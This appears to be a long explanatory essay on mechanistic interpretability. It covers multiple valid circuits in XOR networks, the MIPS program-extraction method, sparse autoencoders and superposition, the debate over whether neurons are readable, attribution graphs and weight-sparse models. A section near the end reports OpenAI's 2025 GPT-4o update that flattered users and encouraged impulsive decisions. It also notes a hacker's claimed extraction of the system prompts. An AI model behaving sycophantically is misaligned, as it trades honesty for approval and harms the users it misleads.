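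The other common strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which have different intermediate steps. To check whether certain neurons hold an intermediate value, a researcher replaces their activations with those from another input and sees whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match their intermediate values to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

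The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network in the experiment had exactly one reading.

The problem doesn't seem to be confined to XOR, though XOR's simplicity may partly explain these numbers. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation doesn't have to get much right, whereas the Clock formula has to fit 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs. Networks trained on several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the same problem in language models, where researchers can get different circuits for one behaviour depending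 on how they carry out the analysis.

Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't single out one explanation either, because many were about equally simple. Stricter tests might, for instance by checking that the parts an explanation leaves out have no effect.

This matters more for removing a behaviour than for only predicting the network's outputs. Any explanation that predicts the outputs well is enough for prediction, but disabling one circuit may leave another that still produces the behaviour.

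### What "the" algorithm can mean

A programmer can write code for the same sorting method in many ways. Similarly, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many possible circuits implement the same algorithm for modular addition. "The" algorithm must therefore mean a group of computations that count as the same for some purpose, and the size of the group depends on that purpose.

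*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes modular addition in terms general enough to cover quite different networks. Transformers like the one above used between three and eight frequencies, while simple one-layer feed-forward networks used half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. Someone studying how networks add in general can reasonably ignore that difference, but predicting which sums a particular network is likely to get wrong requires attention to even smaller differences, such as the one between the Clock and the Pizza.

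*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a more precise definition, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work alike without first describing how either works.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the method samples them. It alters parts of a network that don't matter for the behaviour, which produces variants that should share its interpretation. Two networks count as equivalent if the first network's activations resemble those of its own variants no more closely than they resemble those of the second network. Resemblance here means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other.

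Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they already knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same procedure scored high. Comparisons among the four sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01.

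They also tried it on language models, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. The method's results mostly matched these findings, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the findings to the one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

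That would save a great deal of work, but someone would still have to interpret the small model. To make their variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva also relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. The definition could at most sort the 45,543 readings of the XOR network into groups, without singling one out.

### From a network to a program

Reverse engineering will not get far beyond toy networks if people have to find every algorithm by hand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole process, from a trained network to a Python program, with a method called MIPS.

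MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form. If the hidden states form tight clusters or a regular grid, MIPS labels them with bits or whole numbers. This turns the network into a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce it.

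In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four clusters, which represent two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The finished program adds the way children learn to at school, but in binary. It writes down the last digit of each sum and carries 1 if the sum is more than 1. Because the program is ordinary code, the researchers could also prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not have shown.

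MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given examples of inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't show how current language models would perform. The 52 per cent also somewhat overstates how well MIPS works, because Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that their networks had failed to learn perfectly.

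The tasks MIPS failed on closely resemble ones it solved. It extracted binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and it could keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. In some cases, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it. In others, the network used continuous quantities where MIPS needed whole numbers.

One of the successes also shows how much the simplification step matters. For a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program that was correct but not much use to a reader, because it was full of constants such as 198, 472 and 483. With the step, MIPS produced a readable program that kept the last five numbers and added them.

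Anyone with a downloaded model faces a larger obstacle. MIPS trains its own network and picks the smallest one that works, but they have to work with the network as it is.

A newer idea is to have a language model read the weights, as in Kundu's test on training data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text without any tools. Claude was good at local calculations. For example, it correctly worked out from the statistics stored in one network that training had stopped after about three updates.

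Claude was much worse at saying what the calculations meant. One network sorted photos into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a famous dataset with four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Claude noticed that the output weights fell into these two groups. When the experimenter renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the groups in their new positions. But it named the classes in their usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. Another network recognized types of land in satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Claude mistook it for a classifier of animal photos and decided that the output for trees meant "frog".

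These were mostly single runs, and following 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator may be too much for any reader. The obvious next experiment is to let the model run code, so that it can do the Fourier transforms and deletion tests itself. The same paper cites Weight Oracles, in which researchers trained language models to read weights and let them use ordinary code for some operations. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy at simulating small transformers. But predicting a network's output is easier than explaining how the network works, since running the network gives the output exactly.

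### How hard the search has to be

There may also be a mathematical limit on automation. The feed-forward part of the modular addition network has 512 neurons, which have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible subsets, too many for any computer to test. That alone doesn't make the problem hard, because a route planner can quickly find the shortest of an astronomical number of routes.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask whether circuit finding has a similar shortcut. They prove that for many versions of the problem in simple feed-forward networks, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Many of these versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough or certain dimensions of the network or circuit are small. Some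 less ambitious questions about circuits have efficient solutions.

Sun and Toneva cite this work for the claim that mechanistic interpretability is computationally prohibitive on larger models. That seems too strong. A proof of this kind typically shows how to build a network whose weights encode a puzzle known to be hard, so that finding the circuit would mean solving the puzzle. This shows that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that training produces them. The general problem that logic-solving programs address is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers use these programs every day to check chip designs with huge numbers of variables, because real designs have structure that the programs exploit.

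The modular addition network had structure of this kind. The hard part was thinking of applying a Fourier transform. Once someone did, the five frequencies stood out, and nobody had to search through subsets of neurons. But nobody has proved that larger trained networks are equally regular, and the result of Adolfi and colleagues rules out a general method that always finds the smallest circuit quickly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, but most tools for language models, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, offer no such guarantee, so researchers have to test how well they work.

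## Reading the inside of a large language model

Nanda and colleagues worked out the whole algorithm a model used for modular addition, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so researchers study it in pieces. They choose a type of unit, such as the neuron, and label each unit by what it responds to. They then trace how the units combine to produce a particular output, and test this explanation by changing some units and checking whether the output changes as expected. A mistake at one step carries over into the next, and researchers still disagree about which type of unit to choose.

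### Three features in two neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers between the two matrices of a layer's feed-forward part. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that each stands for several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. In one small language model, researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

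The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to record whether a text is in French, contains code or is about food. It can give each feature its own pair of activations, which are three directions 120 degrees apart:

French: (1, 0)

code: (−0.5, 0.866)

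food: (−0.5, −0.866)

The first neuron looks polysemantic because its activation changes with all three features. The next layer can still detect which feature is present. For each feature, it multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Features present | Activations | French reading | Code reading | Food reading |
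|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text has only one of the three features, the network represents it perfectly. When it has two, each comes out at half strength. When it has all three, they cancel out, and the result is the same as for a text with none. This matters little if the features are rare. If each occurs in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others, about 3 per cent of texts have at least one of them but only 0.03 per cent have two or more. Most of what a language model has to represent is rare in this sense, so training would plausibly produce this kind of overlap.

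A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that there is superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes, one of which can also be shown in two dimensions. A network could store just two features, at (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles. They just don't line up with the neurons, and a researcher can separate them by rotating the axes 45 degrees.

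### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network for separating overlapping features. It takes a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list f in which few entries are above zero, and tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The W's and b's are the autoencoder's own weights, and the weights of the language model don't change. Each column of W_d is a direction, like the three above, and the matching entry of f records how strongly that feature is present. If x has 4,096 entries, f may have tens of thousands or more. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

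L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on the entries of f, and the constant λ sets its size. The columns of W_d are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the columns longer and the entries of f smaller.

In the French text example, x = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2. Setting the French entry to 1 rebuilds x exactly, with a penalty of 0.2. Setting it to 0.9 leaves an error of 0.1² = 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. The autoencoder therefore learns to record the feature slightly too weakly. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

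The penalty can also change which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose that French and code often occur together and the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.866), which is the sum of the French and code directions. The penalty for such a text is 0.4 with two separate features but 0.2 with a single "French code" feature. Training will favour the combined feature even though the network in the example has only three features. A larger autoencoder has room for more such combinations, so the list of features depends partly on the size the researcher chose.

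This may be one reason why different teams got different results from the same model, a discrepancy reported in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular overview from 2026. The overview also describes features that turned out to be vaguer than their labels. For example, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

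The autoencoder also loses information. Researchers measure how much by replacing a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, this usually made predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate was for a single layer, but tracing a calculation through the model requires autoencoders at many layers. Nanda replied that the claim seemed true but that converting a loss into compute is difficult. Newer autoencoders may lose less information, but what they lose could still include what the researcher is looking for.

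In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers using autoencoder features were worse than a linear probe at recognizing harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the raw activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoders can still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, since a probe requires examples of what it should detect. But if the features were the units the model computes with, one would expect them to make good classifiers.

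### Labelling a unit

Researchers usually label a neuron or an autoencoder feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. A 2023 project at OpenAI tested such descriptions by having a language model predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, then scoring how well the predictions matched the real activations. This is a better check than asking whether the description sounds right.

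Looking only at what activates a neuron can be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

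A convincing label for part of a network doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They cite work in which sparse autoencoders and several other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

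One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of its input's structure. The token "Paris" has its own list of numbers even before training, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature in a model that has learned nothing about Paris. Some features found in trained models do come from learned computation, but the usual average scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured them. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. At a minimum, a researcher should repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and check how much of the result remains.

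### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He helped find the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons and started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, so he helped spread the view he now disputes.

He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", later "diy", and later still "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron looks like a strange mixture, but each step makes sense to someone who watched it happen. Watching it requires checkpoints saved during training, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish.

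His other main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

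An experiment on network size gives stronger evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 than any single neuron does. Cammarata improved the network's architecture without changing the training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have more neurons that respond to unrelated things. He reports that their neurons covered broader categories instead, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. This result depends on his judgement of what is related. A language model also has far more things to represent than an image classifier, so it may run out of neurons where the classifier did not.

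For language models, the debate has mostly been about three percentages.

| Model | Date of count | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The second figure comes from Hindustan Times and the other two from Cammarata's essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay in his newsletter thezvi, points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't comparable. They come from different models. The 2023 project also measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new counts cover neurons that have one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning and still respond in ways that a short description doesn't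 predict.

The 90 per cent figure also counts poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 XL an activation can hardly go below zero, so each neuron effectively has one pole. In Qwen3-32B each activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron that was positive for legal Latin and negative for football would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron has two jobs. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81 per cent of neurons have one job on each side, and many of those would still have two jobs in total.

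The two GPT-2 XL figures make a better comparison because they come from the same model. With a sample of 500, the margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the definition matters much more than the sample size. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on "what you view as 'one thing'". Counting weak activations tends to add related topics. The Donald Trump neuron he describes, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump.

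IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda, who now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron illustrates the problem, because a person who had only the label "iy" would never predict that "do it yourself" shares the neuron, even though the history explains how that happened.

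Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from people at OpenAI and are not fully independent. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

The technical paper promised in the essay appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and made a more careful claim. They found that most neurons have a single role or a clearly dominant one, but they say that some are genuinely polysemantic.

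Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons matter at a time. The experts that this model uses for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer between them. Switching off all but the strongest 320, or 7.8 per cent, raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Loss falls very slowly with compute. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to earlier models, it is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so this rise would be like losing a little under half of the training compute. That is still much better than Bushnaq's 2024 estimate for autoencoders, although the models and methods are too different for an exact comparison.

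inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has many more neurons, so the number that had to stay on rose about twentyfold. A large model is therefore cleaner by percentage, but somebody who wants to explain one of its predictions has more neurons to read.

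Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata, although a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

The new work makes a good case for starting with neurons. They are already part of the model, and their strong activations are easier to understand than most researchers believed in 2023. But the work doesn't rule out superposition in language models. If a thousand neurons each carried a small part of some feature, that feature would not be the main job of any of them, and a count of main jobs would miss it.

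### Tracing a single answer

Once the units have labels, researchers try to find out which ones produced a particular output and how they did it. An inexpensive method uses the gradient, which training already uses to adjust the weights. For a neuron with activation h and a predicted token with probability p, the attribution score is

a = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|.

The second factor is how quickly log p changes as the activation changes. If the activation is 2 and the rate is 0.3, the score is 0.6. Switching the neuron off should reduce log p by about 0.6, which would lower a probability of 75 per cent to about 41 per cent. This is an estimate, because it assumes that the rate stays the same as the activation falls to zero.

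An attribution graph connects such scores into a diagram of one answer. Anthropic's Lindsey and colleagues drew many of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward part's output from its input, so their features can replace the feed-forward calculation. For each prompt, they held fixed where the attention parts moved information. The direct effect of each feature on each later one is then a simple product, and the graph keeps the largest of these effects. Extra nodes represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce.

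The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have answered "Austin" by first identifying Texas, or from a learned association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both paths. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin", and a weaker path led directly from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since an association with Dallas alone would not have produced the capital of California.

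The method has serious limits. A graph covers only one prompt, doesn't show why attention moved information from one place to another, and can take hours to read even for a short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from only a minority of the prompts they tried, and the examples in their paper come from those successes.

Transcoders may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary neurons to trace how a model answers the same kind of question about cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's output by changing those neurons. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are", for example), about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's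 behaviour. They conclude that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. If that is right, an outsider with the weights can trace a calculation without the cost of training a second network or the errors that network introduces.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that agreement circuits generally come to need fewer neurons as training continues, even after the model has learned the task, though the decline is uneven. In Pythia 1B, the smallest set that met the paper's test had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000.

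### Testing an account by switching neurons off

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the clearest tests of this kind. Most studies start from a task a person has chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead computed attribution scores in Llama 3.1 8B for 10 million prompts and looked for groups of neurons that were important together more often than expected by chance. They then tested the groups on another 10 million prompts.

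One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. With the six neurons switched off, the top prediction becomes "crucial", which is wrong after "an".

The researchers repeated this on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". On average, the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.57, and switching off the six neurons changed that by 0.42. Switching off six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts, so the group is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, they switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, except four that are important on a large share of all prompts. The probability then changed by only 0.08.

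The result is impressive, but the six neurons don't produce the output on their own. The attention parts and the other 26 layers ran as usual, and something in them must make "essential" a better choice than "apple".

Switching off any single neuron in the group did almost no damage. The neurons seem to mostly push toward the same result, so it changes only when several are missing. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. This is a practical form of the problem with the XOR network, where many different circuits passed the same test.

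### Making the network easier to read

Developers could train models that are easier to read, rather than look for better tools. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced nearly all of a small transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

The circuits they found for simple tasks in Python code were small enough to follow completely. One closes a string with the right quotation mark. It records whether the string opened with a single or a double mark, uses attention to copy that information to the end of the string, and predicts the matching mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers kept only this circuit, but failed when they removed it.

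*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar result on natural language, using a related design. Eleven neurons were enough to predict "eat" when a hungry character in a story goes looking for something. They included neurons for the character's hunger and for the words "for", "something" and "to". This circuit scored 0.95 on a measure that compares the circuit alone with the intact model. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely, and made unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

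A sparse model, in which few weights are nonzero, needs far more computing to train and use than an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because processors are built to multiply full matrices. Gao and colleagues' models were much less capable than commercial ones. The approach also offers little to someone who wants to understand an existing model, because the readable network is a new one that may do the same task differently.

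Parameter decomposition works on an existing model and leaves its abilities as they are. It splits the weights themselves, where an autoencoder splits the activations. For a matrix of weights W, the method looks for simpler matrices that add up to it:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training chooses the P's so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input. If one part of W handled the capitals of countries and another the names of young animals, removing the animal part should not change the answer to a question about France's capital. Because the parts add up to W, they leave no remainder like the one autoencoders leave in the activations. The method can also split the attention matrices, which transcoders do not cover.

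These methods take a lot of computation. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, and 1,000 unrestricted parts would need 16.8 billion. Later versions restrict each part to a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which takes only 8,192 numbers, so 1,000 parts need about 8.2 million. Finding the right parts still requires a long optimization with many runs of the model. Bushnaq and other researchers introduced these methods in 2025 and first tested them on toy networks whose correct decomposition they already knew.

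### From labels to behaviour

A label for every neuron would not be enough to predict what a model does, because neurons act in combination. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda's deeper worry about Cammarata's programme is that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

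The number of unexplained poles is also large. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B left 2 to 4 per cent of poles not yet understood. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the same share would be about 18,000 to 37,000 poles.

Even a good description of a neuron may predict its firing less well than its score suggests. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model their descriptions and asked it to pick out the passages on which a neuron fires. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the language model is right 95 per cent of the time whether the neuron fires or not. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picked would be right. It is also easier to tell a passage that activates a Colorado neuron from random text than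 to tell which of two passages about Colorado will activate it.

In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. Most earlier labels would probably do worse, but the test replaces only one neuron at a time, and errors could add up when thousands are replaced together.

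Some tasks don't require the labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons chosen by their labels generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found much the same with autoencoder features. Labels are more useful when there are no examples to train on, as when an auditor is looking for a behaviour nobody has described yet.

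Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a model's ordinary behaviour their neuron groups could explain. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of up to 128 neurons passed all their tests for at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Even on those prompts, the explanation covers only the feed-forward parts of those layers. The other prompts may depend on computations spread over too many neurons for this method, or the search may have missed the right groups.

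## How well developers understand their own models

Developers find the weights of their own models about as hard to read as anyone else does, but they know a lot that isn't in the weights. They know most about how they made their models. They have a fair idea of how average performance changes with scale and how their models behave on tests, but they can rarely explain why a model gave a particular answer.

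### Four kinds of knowledge

The developer has the training recipe and the records of failed runs, so it can say which data and rewards went into a model, but this is different from knowing what training produced. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei compares training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. Similarly, a developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model develop from these.

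To predict the effect of scale, a developer trains a series of small models, plots their loss against the compute used, and extends the line. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.05, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. That 11 per cent drop is useful to know before paying for a large run. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the line doesn't show which new abilities the larger model will have. Developers also have to measure the exponent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that no theory can yet predict it reliably in realistic settings.

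Tests give direct evidence of behaviour, but only of behaviour that somebody thought to measure and that happens often enough to show up. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

Developers know least about the reasons for particular answers. When a model summarizes a financial document, Amodei writes, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chose certain words over others. He reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would be at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. This estimate is only valid if autoencoder features are the right units to count, which Cammarata and others now dispute.

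Even so, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly that researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems inside advanced models within five to ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems this way by 2027.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty.)

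Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

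The rollout ended on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could restore that version without knowing the cause of the problem because it still had the old weights.

OpenAI looked for the cause by reviewing what it had changed in training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

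A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on approval. Each change moves a fifth of the total weight from the main reward to approval.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
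| 0.2 (either change alone) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Either change alone still favours honesty, but the two together favour flattery, so a developer that tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. A better test would be to repeat the post-training with different combinations of the three changes it named (there are eight), but OpenAI reported no such experiment. It also didn't mention examining the model's activations. It seems to have traced the problem entirely from the model's behaviour and its knowledge of how it had trained the model.

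Outsiders had much less evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt to suppress the flattery, so we should expect differences even if the weights caused it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI showed that the model's behaviour broke its rules, which falls slightly short of showing what goals the model had. Determining those goals would probably require examining the model's internals.

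### What Anthropic found inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of the internals of its own models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers searched for concepts that Claude was using and could put into words, but hadn't written down.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer receives and adds to. Call this list h after some middle layer. A small change in h changes the final list too, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. The researchers calculated how strongly each number in h affects each number in the final list, and averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. The readout is then

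softmax(W · norm(J h)).

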